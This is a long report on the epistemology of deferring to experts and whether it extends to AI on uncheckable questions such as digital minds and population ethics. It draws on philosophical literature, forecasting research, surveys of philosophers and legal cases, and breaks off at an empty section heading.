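# Does trust in human philosophers and experts justify trusting AI on questions nobody can check?

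## What is the argument that we already trust experts we cannot check?

People hold most of their beliefs about medicine, engineering and science on somebody else's word. Philosophers who study knowledge call this deference, which means accepting a claim because a source asserts it, without being convinced by the reasons for it oneself. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions in nearly every field, including some that no human can settle. Sceptics say that nobody should defer to an AI on such questions. A common reply, known as the expert analogy, is that relying on AI would be nothing new, because society already relies on experts whom laypeople cannot check. A layperson here is someone without expertise in the field in question, however able in others.

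One of the questions at stake is the moral status of digital minds, meaning programs that might think or feel. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a program that pleads with its users not to delete it. Engineers can record everything the program does and inspect its workings, but two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether deleting it wrongs anyone.

The other example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It compares ten million people with superb lives, at 100 units of well-being each, with ten billion people whose lives are barely happy, at 1 unit each. The small population has the higher average, 100 units against 1, but the large one has the higher total, ten billion units against one billion. Someone who thinks the total counts must prefer the large population, and someone who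 thinks the average counts must prefer the small one. Population data cannot settle which of them is right.

People may want to ask AI such questions partly because decisions may depend on the answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists consciousness and moral patienthood (whether a being matters morally for its own sake) among the questions we probably have to get right for the future to go well, though he denies that anyone must solve them now. He also thinks people may want AIs to make ethical and policy decisions in settings that humans cannot easily follow, such as the early settlement of space. The blogger Matthew Adelstein goes much further. In an interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, he discussed his view that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future.

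### Three meanings of "cannot check"

The phrase "experts we cannot check" covers at least three different situations, and much of the expert analogy's appeal comes from treating them as the same.

Sometimes a claim is uncheckable only for now. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2030 before 2030, but the forecaster may have a track record of earlier predictions whose outcomes are now known. Carlsmith makes this point about predictions of AI progress, which people can partly assess by grading forecasts that covered a shorter period or were made longer ago.

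In other cases, experts can check a claim but the person trusting it cannot. A layperson cannot follow a proof that runs to hundreds of pages, so they rely on mathematicians who can check it. If those mathematicians find a gap, the author has to fill it or withdraw the result.

Other questions have proposed answers that nobody can test without relying on the same kind of judgment that is in dispute. This report calls only these questions "uncheckable." Philosophers do test moral theories, in a way. One theory says that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being. If everyone in a world lives in torment, at minus 100, and the population doubles by adding people at minus 90, the average rises to minus 95. The theory therefore counts the addition of these miserable lives as an improvement. Many people find that absurd and drop the theory. But calling it absurd is itself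 a moral judgment, so the example gives someone who does not share that judgment no error to correct. Carlsmith observes that ethicists never get the kind of empirical feedback that forecasters eventually get. They can see opinion converge over time, but this does not show that it has converged on the truth.

The sceptic needs this last meaning. Someone who rejected whatever they couldn't check yet, or couldn't check themselves, would have to reject weather forecasts and dentistry, and the expert analogy would easily refute them. The analogy has trouble with the last meaning because its stock examples are dentists, pilots, structural engineers and others whose work can be checked. People can see whether a bridge stands, and other engineers can redo the calculations.

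Some familiar experts fit the sceptic's case less well, because judges, clergy and hospital ethics committees all give rulings that no experiment could confirm. Even a surgeon who calls an operation "worth the risk" is making two claims. One is about the odds of survival, which other doctors can check against records. The other is a judgment about whether a longer life is worth more pain, which no record can confirm. Patients often accept both claims together.

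### The two arguments

The sceptical argument, spelled out, runs like this:

1. Some of the questions that people may put to an AI are uncheckable.
2. A person should defer to a source only with good reason to think it reliable on questions of that kind.
3. The most direct reason of this sort is a track record, and uncheckable questions do not produce one.
4. No other evidence about an AI makes up for the lack.
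5. Therefore, people should not defer to an AI on uncheckable questions.

The expert analogy attacks the fourth premise from the side, by pointing to humans:

1. People defer to human experts whose answers they cannot check.
2. They are often right to do so.
3. Deferring to an AI on an uncheckable question does not differ from this in any way that matters.
4. Therefore, people can be right to defer to an AI on uncheckable questions.

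Both arguments are valid or nearly valid, so the question is whether their premises are true. In the expert analogy, that depends largely on what "cannot check" means in the first premise. If it means that the layperson personally cannot check, the first two premises are plainly true, but the third looks false, because other dentists can catch a bad dentist and nobody can catch a bad answer about digital minds in the same way. If it means that nobody can check, the third premise becomes much more plausible, but the first becomes a claim about how people treat moral philosophers, priests and judges, and it needs evidence. The second premise, that people are right to treat them that way, becomes controversial.

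The analogy also supports a more modest charge of inconsistency. Anyone who accepts a human philosopher's word on the moral status of digital minds but rejects an AI's needs to explain the difference. So does anyone who accepts the more speculative claims of public intellectuals, which rarely get quick feedback either, but rejects an AI's. The challenge is fair, but a sceptic can answer it by deferring to neither humans nor AI, which is consistent and gives no support to trusting AI.

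### Can anyone know what nobody can verify?

Some writers think the case for deferring to AI doesn't depend on our trust in human experts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "principle of epistemic deference". He argued that the beliefs of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He concluded: "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." He was discussing how to choose values for such a system. He thought our present understanding of what is right is probably deeply flawed, so it would be better to delegate some of the thinking than to guess.

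The conclusion is hard to resist if we accept the premise, but the premise assumes we already know that the system is superior. It also covers only "most topics", so ethics could be an exception. Someone facing an actual AI has to work out whether it is better than humans at the particular subject in question. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, ties authority more closely to evidence, arguing that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because of their demonstrated reliability. This works well for a system that reads X-rays, but the sceptic's question comes up again in population ethics, where it is unclear how a system could demonstrate reliability.

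In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but points out that humans know many unverifiable things. We know that stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, that no leprechaun popped into his bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with a false look of age. His examples from philosophy are that the external world is real and that average utilitarianism (the theory that failed the torment case above) is not the right moral view. He argues that humans were not selected for getting such things right, but evolved intelligence because it helped them reproduce, and gained some philosophical ability along with it. Developers will plausibly aim at philosophical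 competence more directly than evolution did, so he expects AIs eventually to surpass us at it.

Adelstein gives two answers to the possible objection that humans have privileged access to ethics because moral facts are facts about what humans would value under ideal conditions. First, the objection doesn't explain our other unverifiable knowledge, since our attitudes don't determine whether God exists or which theory of time is correct. Second, if moral facts did depend on our attitudes, an AI would have an easier job, because we can verify what people would care about in given circumstances. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AIs capable of getting the important moral questions right are possible even in principle, and he says that the analogy with humans does not settle the matter.

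The argument does defeat the crude sceptical view that nobody can know an unverifiable claim, which undermines itself because it is unverifiable too. But the argument supports deference less well than it seems to. The belief about distant stars rests on ordinary scientific inference, which people constantly test on nearer objects. A verdict on the ten billion barely happy people has no comparable support. The philosophical examples are more relevant, but a person who rejects average utilitarianism because of the torment case has followed an argument rather than taken someone's word. That humans have some philosophical knowledge shows that an AI could have it too, but not that a layperson could tell which AI or philosopher has it. Adelstein's own list illustrates the difficulty, since he claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a much-disputed puzzle about probability, and then invites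 readers who disagree to substitute an example of their own.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and a long-standing writer on AI safety, is more worried. He complains that nobody has an explicit account of what good philosophy is. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compared philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators at the time were notorious for giving four or six fingers. He thought the problem with hands was solvable because anyone can spot a bad one, anatomy is well understood, and developers can always take more photographs. He thought philosophy had none of these advantages. He later added that the hands had become a lot better, as one would expect from his comparison.

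Wei Dai's earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), describes the problem more exactly. In mathematics, a proof can end a debate, perhaps after a couple of extra rounds to find and repair flaws. Philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds after which the debate is over. He likens it to a theoretical computer that may revise its output at any time. The computer counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final output is correct, but it never signals that it has stopped, so an observer could be looking at the right answer and have no way of knowing. He would like an understanding of "doing philosophy" at least as good as our present understanding of doing mathematics or science.

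Wei Dai's worry applies to human experts too. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay in January 2026, he wrote that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree. If nobody can say what makes philosophy good, nobody can say whether a professor's work is good either, so his worry counts against the second premise of the expert analogy as much as the third.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though a non-natural one like mathematics, and is much less distinctive than many people, including philosophers, believe. If he is right, fewer questions may be strictly uncheckable than the sceptic supposes. He would still need to explain why philosophers find it so hard to settle disputes.

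### Deference and advice

This does not apply to every use of an AI in philosophy. Suppose someone who favours the average view asks an AI about it, and the AI replies with the torment case. She sees the problem and changes her mind. Her new belief does not depend on the AI's reliability, because the example would have given her the same reason if she had found it on a scrap of paper. She is treating the AI's reply as advice, which means she uses the source for arguments and judges them herself. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's work on epistemic authority suggests a test for telling advice from deference. A person is deferring if the source's assertion of the opposite would, on its own, have given her reason to believe the opposite.

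Deference also comes in degrees, and a little probability theory shows what it depends on. Say a person gives probability *p* to the claim that deleting the pleading program is wrong, and an AI asserts that it is. Let *r* be the chance that the AI answers such a question correctly, whichever answer is true. If the person treats the AI's verdict purely as evidence, the new probability should be

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

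A person who starts at *p* = 0.3 should move to about 0.79 if the AI has *r* = 0.9, stay at 0.3 if *r* = 0.5, and drop to about 0.10 if *r* = 0.2. The person therefore needs an estimate of *r*. For a forecaster, one can estimate it from old forecasts. For an uncheckable question, there are no known correct answers to compare against, so any estimate has to come from indirect checks, meaning evidence about the source (such as its credentials, its interests or its agreement with others) rather than about the claim.

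Whoever selects the arguments when giving advice can influence the verdict. Still, a sceptic can welcome an AI's arguments without taking its word for the conclusion, so examples of people learning from philosophers' *arguments* don't support taking an AI's word.

The expert analogy works only if laypeople actually defer to human experts, most obviously philosophers, on uncheckable questions and are right to do so. Pointing out that everyone trusts a dentist does not establish this. An AI must also be able to have whatever makes deference to those experts reasonable. For example, if laypeople trust a philosopher because she shares their human nature, or because rival philosophers would publicly contradict her, answering the same questions is not enough to justify trusting an AI in the same way.

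## How do people judge experts whose claims they cannot check?

It is reasonable to defer to an expert only if a non-expert can recognise some sign of her expertise. Plato raised a doubt about this in the *Charmides*, an early dialogue in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. A patient could question the supposed doctor about health and disease, but only another doctor could tell whether the answers were right, and a patient who knew that much medicine would hardly need the doctor.

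The philosopher John Hardwig reached a similar conclusion about modern experts in papers published in 1985 and 1991. A layperson usually doesn't know an expert's reasons for a claim and couldn't assess them, so Hardwig held that the layperson has to rely on the expert blindly. He still thought that a patient who trusts a good doctor can come to know what is wrong with him. But a quack's patient may trust in exactly the same way and end up with a false belief. Hardwig's view would suit defenders of the expert analogy, because it implies that people already trust doctors blindly and would be doing nothing new by trusting an AI the same way.

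### What a layperson can find out

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reason to think that the expert has good ones. Suppose a passer-by states a mathematical theorem that the listener understands but has never thought about. The listener has more reason to believe it if he recognises the speaker as a mathematics professor than if the speaker is a nine-year-old. Similarly, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes shut can reasonably believe someone nearby who is describing the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, what the listener learns about the speaker changes how far he should trust what the speaker says.

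Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- whether other experts agree with one or the other;
- what people who are able to assess experts think of each, including the degrees and licences they have awarded;
- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

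All of these can mislead. A practised debater may sound like the better expert, ten followers who repeat their leader add no evidence for his claim, and outsiders can hardly see a bias that a whole field shares. Credentials depend on the opinion of other experts. A medical board licenses people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the board considers basic, and an association of astrologers could license its members in the same way.

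Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of the five. But it brings back Plato's problem, since a layperson who knows nothing about a field seems unable to judge whether its experts' past answers were right. Goldman's solution is that laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that they cannot check now. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can judge it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it that day by looking up. Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" while only experts can judge it and "exoteric" once laypeople can too. If laypeople can later see that someone repeatedly got esoteric claims right, she presumably knows something they do not.

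The same thing happens when a mechanic names the faulty part and replacing it makes the car start. Luck rarely explains such successes, because many of these questions have far more than two possible answers. A random guess at a yes-or-no question has one chance in two of being right, but a random pick from ten thousand medicines, only one of which works, has one chance in ten thousand.

Few laypeople look up an expert's track record, and Goldman admits that a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot. But one proven expert can support trust in many others. If she trains students, they have probably learned the methods that made her successful, and if she vouches for a colleague, that is some evidence that the colleague is competent. A patient who has never looked into his doctor's results can therefore trust the doctor because she went to a medical school whose graduates have long cured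 people. For doctors, this is a good answer to Hardwig, but it assumes that the chain starts with someone whose answers laypeople could once check.

### Fields with no test for outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks what happens in fields where no such chain can start.

In some fields, any adult can test for expertise, as by watching an axe-thrower aim at a target. Judging aeronautical engineers takes a little more reasoning. Nguyen can barely understand what an engineer says about airplanes, but he trusts the discipline as a whole because planes rarely crash. This trust gives him reason to trust the discipline's licences and its peer review (in which specialists vet papers before publication), and through them the individual engineer.

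In other fields, only specialists can tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he cannot distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders cannot judge particle physics either, but nuclear engineers depend on its results, and everyone can see whether a reactor works or a bomb goes off. An outsider who trusts nuclear engineers for that reason can also trust the physicists they rely on.

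Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test of its own and no link to a field that has one. Only an expert in such a field can tell its good experts from its bad ones. He thinks isolation comes in degrees, and that a field can work like an island for a while without quite being one. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whose work Nguyen draws on, attributes the collapse of the mortgage bubble partly to how hard it was for outsiders to check high-end finance. Millgram also gives the example of a university dean who has to hire a professor outside her own field. She cannot judge the candidates' work, so she has to ask the department.

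Nguyen thinks ethics is one of the most likely islands, though he doesn't try to prove it. A very morally sensitive person gives good moral advice, but an immoral listener won't recognise it as good. He also sees no field outside ethics that depends on the results of ethics the way reactor design depends on physics.

A link between two fields helps outsiders judge experts only if a mistake in one would cause visible trouble in the other. If physicists were badly wrong about neutrons, nuclear reactors would not run. Hospitals, courts and economists all use moral conclusions, but a mistake in those conclusions need not cause such trouble. An economist who estimates the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, for example, has to decide how much the welfare of people in 2150 counts today. If the economist gives them too little weight, the calculation still runs, and the only sign of the error is a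 policy that some people consider unjust.

Philosophy as a whole is a harder case, and Nguyen includes it only with a "perhaps". Part of it can be tested outside the field. Computer engineers build on formal logic, which philosophers helped to develop, and computers plainly work. That is a reason to trust a logician about logic, but a much weaker reason to trust one about population ethics, because a logician with no moral judgement could have done the same work.

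### Is moral advice useless to the people who need it?

Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, argued in 2007 that nobody is in a position to use expert moral advice, a conclusion Nguyen reports and disputes. Cholbi grants that there are moral experts, meaning people who very reliably give correct moral advice, and that they can recognise one another. But he argues that experts don't need the advice, and that the non-experts who do need it cannot tell whether it is good. Asking the adviser for her reasons doesn't help them, because it takes moral expertise to tell good moral reasons from bad ones.

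Nguyen replies that Cholbi has divided people into complete novices and full experts, when hardly anyone is a complete novice about right and wrong. People with some moral competence can use it to find someone better. In one of his cases, a teacher has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. He hasn't made up his mind, but his friend Samantha has. She is faster than he is, and they almost always agree on questions they have both thought through, so he defers to her. In another case, a man who knows he tends to misjudge racial matters describes a Halloween costume to his friend Jed, who tells him it is insensitive. The man can't see the problem, but he has found Jed clear-sighted on the moral questions he can judge for himself, so he wears a different costume.

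Both men reasonably defer on a moral question, which is more than Cholbi allows. But their trust depends on having compared their friends' judgements with their own over a long acquaintance. If a person rates others by how often they agree with him, it seems he can never have grounds to think anyone a better judge than himself, because every disagreement counts against the other person. Nguyen answers this problem with the case of Scott, an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments that change his student's mind. Each time, the student comes to see his earlier view as naive. He weighs every argument himself, but the better ones keep coming from Scott, which is evidence that Scott is the better judge.

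Nobody can turn this sort of private evidence into proof that everyone has to accept. The philosopher Sarah McGrath observed that ethics has nothing like an eye exam to show whose moral judgement is faulty. Nguyen considers this problem insurmountable on an island, because people with different moral outlooks will choose different experts and so can't settle a dispute by consulting one. A company that wanted to certify an AI's moral judgement would face the same problem if people disagreed about the right answers to the exam.

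Nguyen worries most about the runaway echo chamber. People on a cognitive island choose their advisers with the same abilities they hope the advisers will correct. If those abilities are sound to begin with, good advisers will improve them. But an enraged racist will choose more fanatical racists as advisers, take their agreement as confirmation and become worse. This can happen even if he is diligent and honest and nobody deceives him.

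A small calculation shows who is at risk. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly with probability *a*, an adviser does so with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. They will then agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 74% of questions, and with an adviser who is right 20% of the time on 32%. If she picks the adviser she agrees with more often, she will pick the better one. Someone who is right 30% of the time will agree with the better adviser on 34% of questions and with the worse one on 62%, so the same method leads him to the worse one. Agreement is a sign of reliability only for people who are themselves right more than half the time, and people cannot check whether they are when the questions are uncheckable.

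We could avoid choosing whom to trust by letting everyone influence us equally. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this worked only if more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

### A proof that mathematicians trusted for decades

A field can be extremely hard for outsiders and still have a test. One example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is roughly a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube that leave it looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of eighteen infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

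The hard part was proving that nothing is missing from the list. The proof fills between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker write in *Big mathematics* that mathematicians could in principle check each article, but the whole is difficult or impossible to understand. The specialists agreed around 1980 that the work was complete, and by December 1985 the general public could read about the 15,000-page proof in Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. But nobody had yet published a full treatment of one of the major cases. Specialists noticed the gap, and two of them, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith, closed it in 2004.

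In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups that a computer has checked from beginning to end. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The published articles contained many errors, most of them minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but the team also had to resolve 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) takes an alternative route. Mathematicians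 had written almost all of the original proof by the early 1980s, so the mistake had probably gone unnoticed for about four decades.

The theorem the mathematicians trusted was true, but they were wrong about one of the arguments for it. Outsiders no longer have to take the word of a hundred group theorists. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, readers of AI-written Lean code need to run some tests before they rely on it. They can run those tests without mastering thousands of pages of group theory.

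Philosophers also work mainly with arguments, some of which a computer could check. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy certain short lists of plausible conditions all at once. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm every step of such a proof, but it couldn't settle which condition to give up, and that is what philosophers disagree about. Some accept that a huge population of barely happy people could be better than a smaller, very happy one, while others would give up almost any other condition to avoid that conclusion. Group theorists avoid this problem because they start from the same definitions and axioms.

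No future date will settle a claim in population ethics the way 22 April 2130 will settle the eclipse prediction. The closest thing to a track record in ethics is perhaps an unpopular view that later won general acceptance. Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1780s that the law should not punish sex between men, and most people in Britain now agree. Whether people count this for or against him depends on whether they share the modern view.

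### When nobody keeps score

Political experts fall between astronomers and moral philosophers, because their forecasts do come true or fail but the public seldom goes back to check. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock checked more than 80,000 forecasts, which he collected over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers: no change, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it. The experts had to say how likely each was.

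On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. Specialists forecasting in their own field did no better than experts from other fields, although both groups beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues. Goldman mentions a similar case from psychology, where Robyn Dawes argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful, despite their credentials.

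Political forecasting may be very hard, so these results don't show that experts on other subjects are only guessing. They are better evidence about how the public judges experts. The weak forecasters kept their reputations because hardly anyone had collected the available evidence against them. Starting in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues ran forecasting tournaments, scored everyone, and found a small group who stayed ahead of the rest from year to year. Nobody could score a tournament on the moral status of digital minds, so if the public overrates some philosophers and ignores better ones, it has no comparable way to find out.

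### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) that Goldman's list often fails even in ordinary science. He accepts that people use this kind of evidence and that it is the right kind. But he argues that when a dispute between experts persists, laypeople lack the expertise to use the evidence well.

Even a mechanic's track record is less informative than it looks. A driver can see that his new brake pads work, but not whether he needed them. To find out, he would have to compare the advice that different mechanics gave to a large number of drivers assigned to them at random. In bigger disputes, the experts may not agree on what the record is, and then a layperson can't settle it either. For example, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm that COVID-19 lockdowns did to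 public health, which depends partly on how many people an economic slump kills. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, and a separate finding that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

Credentials have the same weakness, because in a lasting dispute both sides usually have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with opponents of mainstream climate science. Levy compares a layperson who tries to pick the winner of such a dispute to an expert who makes confident judgements outside her own field. Philosophers call this "epistemic trespassing" and consider the expert's judgements there unreliable, and a layperson has even less to base a judgement on.

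Levy thinks the items on Goldman's list only extend trust people already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the professors it appoints, but people who trust different institutions can check credentials just as carefully and end up believing the opposite. He says the correct advice is to "trust well", but concedes that this may not be very useful. He would rather work on changing people's surroundings, for example by giving more reliable news sources a wider reach.

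The objection is strong for lasting disputes but much weaker elsewhere. Levy himself says that when a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over. Nobody needs special training to see that planes stay up. Trust may have begun with something equally easy to see. Goldman suggests that small children watch adults talk about the cat or the toy in front of them, and so learn that people usually know what they are talking about. In philosophy, however, lasting disputes are normal, so the objection fully applies to anyone trying to choose a philosopher.

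Thomas Grundmann, in an essay also called *Experts*, thinks track records can identify experts only in fields that make predictions, which in his view excludes philosophy, mathematics and history. He says laypeople should instead trust science as an institution to select competent people, because under good conditions it requires training or talent, rewards rigour and keeps competition open. They should then believe whatever most of those people agree on. They should stop deferring if they learn that the institution has broken its own standards, as happened with Lysenkoism, the politically enforced biology of the Soviet Union.

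Academic philosophers meet many of Grundmann's standards. They train for years, publish through peer review and criticise one another's work. But they disagree about population ethics and digital minds, so a layperson who uses his method can identify the philosophers without learning which of them to believe.

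## How much do laypeople defer to philosophers?

Some questions have an answer that most philosophers accept, so a layperson who wanted to defer to them would at least know what to believe. The fullest record of philosophers' views is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Bourget and Chalmers describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them permanent staff at universities in English-speaking countries. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the online survey, each answering at least 50 of its 100 questions.

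More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, so the American public is the fairest comparison. The left-hand figures below are for philosophers who accept or lean toward a view. The right-hand figures are from Gallup polls of American adults.

| Question | Philosophers, 2020 | American public |
|---|---|---|
| God | 67% atheism, 19% theism | 81% believed in God in 2022 |
| Capital punishment | 75% impermissible, 18% permissible | 55% favoured it for murder in 2020 |
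| Abortion in the first three months | 82% permissible, 13% impermissible | 69% said in 2023 that it should generally be legal |
| Eating meat | 45% impermissible, 48% permissible | 4% called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan in 2023 |

Most philosophers disagree with most Americans about God and the death penalty. The philosophers who answered the survey may differ from those who ignored it, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse a split of 67 to 19. The two majorities agree on early abortion, though Gallup's question was about the law. When Gallup asked in 2020 whether abortion was morally acceptable, without mentioning the stage of pregnancy, 44% said it was and 47% said it was wrong. The comparison on meat is the loosest, because Gallup's question was about what people eat and the survey's was about what philosophers think is permissible, and some philosophers who object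 to eating meat probably still eat it.

To find out whether Americans defer to philosophers, someone would have to tell them what most philosophers think and see whether they changed their minds. Neither these gaps nor the agreement about early abortion can settle the question. Probably few people outside universities know that three-quarters of philosophers oppose the death penalty, and nobody can defer to a view she has never heard of. Americans could also have reached the same view as philosophers on early abortion without any help. The gaps do suggest that philosophers' views are less widely known than doctors' views. Nearly everyone, including smokers, knows that doctors think smoking is dangerous.

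Even a well-informed layperson would have to decide which philosophers to count. In the 2009 round of the survey, about 70% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, although most philosophers overall were atheists. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject.

Philosophers have no majority view on digital minds for anyone to adopt. On the 2020 survey's question about which kinds of beings are conscious, 39% said that some future AI systems would be, 27% said that none would, and the rest took neither side. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer any of their results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

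### A court and a parliament

Judges and legislators sometimes hear from philosophers directly, so ignorance of the advice can't explain how they respond to it. In 1997 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether states could forbid doctors to help dying patients end their lives. It had received a joint argument, now usually called the Philosophers' Brief, from six eminent philosophers: Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson. The Philosophers' Brief argued that competent adults have a right to make such intimate decisions by their own convictions, and that a state could guard against rash or pressured choices but could not ban the help altogether. It also argued that there is no moral difference between a doctor who switches off a ventilator so that a willing patient will die and one who prescribes a lethal drug for the same purpose.

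Rawls and Nozick were famous for disagreeing about justice, so their agreement here should have impressed anyone counting experts as Goldman describes. The Court ruled unanimously against the right they had defended. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion relied heavily on the long history of American laws against assisting suicide, and he left the public to continue the debate.

The Court's decision is weaker evidence of non-deference than it looks. The judges had to decide what the Constitution protects, and they could have accepted everything the philosophers said about morality and still voted the same way. A legal brief also offers reasons for a court to weigh, so filing one isn't a request for deference. But the judges would almost certainly have deferred to six leading engineers who told them a bridge was about to fall down, rather than weighing the warning as one more argument.

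Britain has a better example of a philosopher's conclusions becoming law. In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee recommended in 1984 that scientists be allowed to study human embryos, under licence, for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, the "primitive streak" appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into identical twins. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

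Warnock was one of 16 members. The others included several doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and the biologist Anne McLaren, who explained the embryology to the rest. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and another four objected to creating embryos for research. The majority conceded that no single stage of development is biologically decisive, but gave public anxiety as a reason for fixing a precise limit. A philosopher trying to discover when an embryo begins to matter morally would not normally treat public anxiety as evidence.

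Parliament was also slow to agree. In 1985, after the report came out, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists, doctors and patients then campaigned for years, and in 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

Zagzebski's test for deference is to consider what someone would have believed if the source had said the opposite, and the result here is mixed. If the committee had recommended 12 days or 16, Parliament might well have enacted that number, so its members perhaps deferred on exactly where to draw the line. They clearly did not take the committee's word that the research was acceptable at all. Any trust they had was in a committee representing several professions and moral outlooks. It is hard to believe that they would have enacted the same limit just because Warnock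 had defended it in a philosophy journal.

### Taking a friend's word

Many philosophers suspect that it is odd to simply believe other people's moral opinions. In 2014 Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that would answer ethical questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Relying on Google Morals seemed wrong to him even though relying on Google Maps seemed perfectly reasonable, and he wanted to know why.

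In *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, Andow (2019) tested whether other people share this reaction. He recruited 301 people online and asked each of them about one kind of claim: that a painting is large, that a painting is beautiful, or that an action is immoral. They imagined believing the claim solely because a friend had told them, and then rated whether they would know it to be true, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 47 for the large painting, −22 for the immoral action and −38 for the beautiful painting. When the belief came from first-hand experience, the average for the immoral action was 37.

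Participants also thought it less legitimate to rely on a friend about morality than about size. Those who believed that people often disagree about a subject, or often deceive one another about it, tended to think it less legitimate to rely on a friend about that subject. Each belief statistically accounted for about 35% of the difference between morality and size, although the two shares may overlap. Neither belief explained why people thought a friend's word could not give them moral *knowledge*.

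One possible explanation is that people who defer about right and wrong seem not to be true to themselves. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested this idea with a story about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to worry about eating it. A friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes a vegetarian. In one version she thinks the matter through before she agrees, and in the other she just believes her friend. About 450 people each read one version. On a five-point scale, they rated their feelings about Eleanor at 3.60 when she thought for herself and 2.86 when she deferred. When she deferred, they also disagreed, on average, that she was being true to herself (2.50, against 3.82 when she thought for herself).

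In a second study, with about 900 people, Brick added a version in which Eleanor asks her friend how to cook meat. On the cooking question, people felt as warmly toward her when she deferred as when she looked into it herself, with an average of 4.94 out of 7 in both cases. On the moral question, deferring lowered her average from 4.81 to 4.11. In both studies, ratings of how true Eleanor was to herself accounted for more than two-thirds of the effect of moral deference on people's feelings about her.

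That figure may exaggerate the role of authenticity, because the same people gave both ratings within a minute or so, and anyone who disliked Eleanor for another reason could have marked her down on both. The disapproval was also mild, since the deferring Eleanor scored 4.11, just above neutral.

### Whom do people regard as moral experts?

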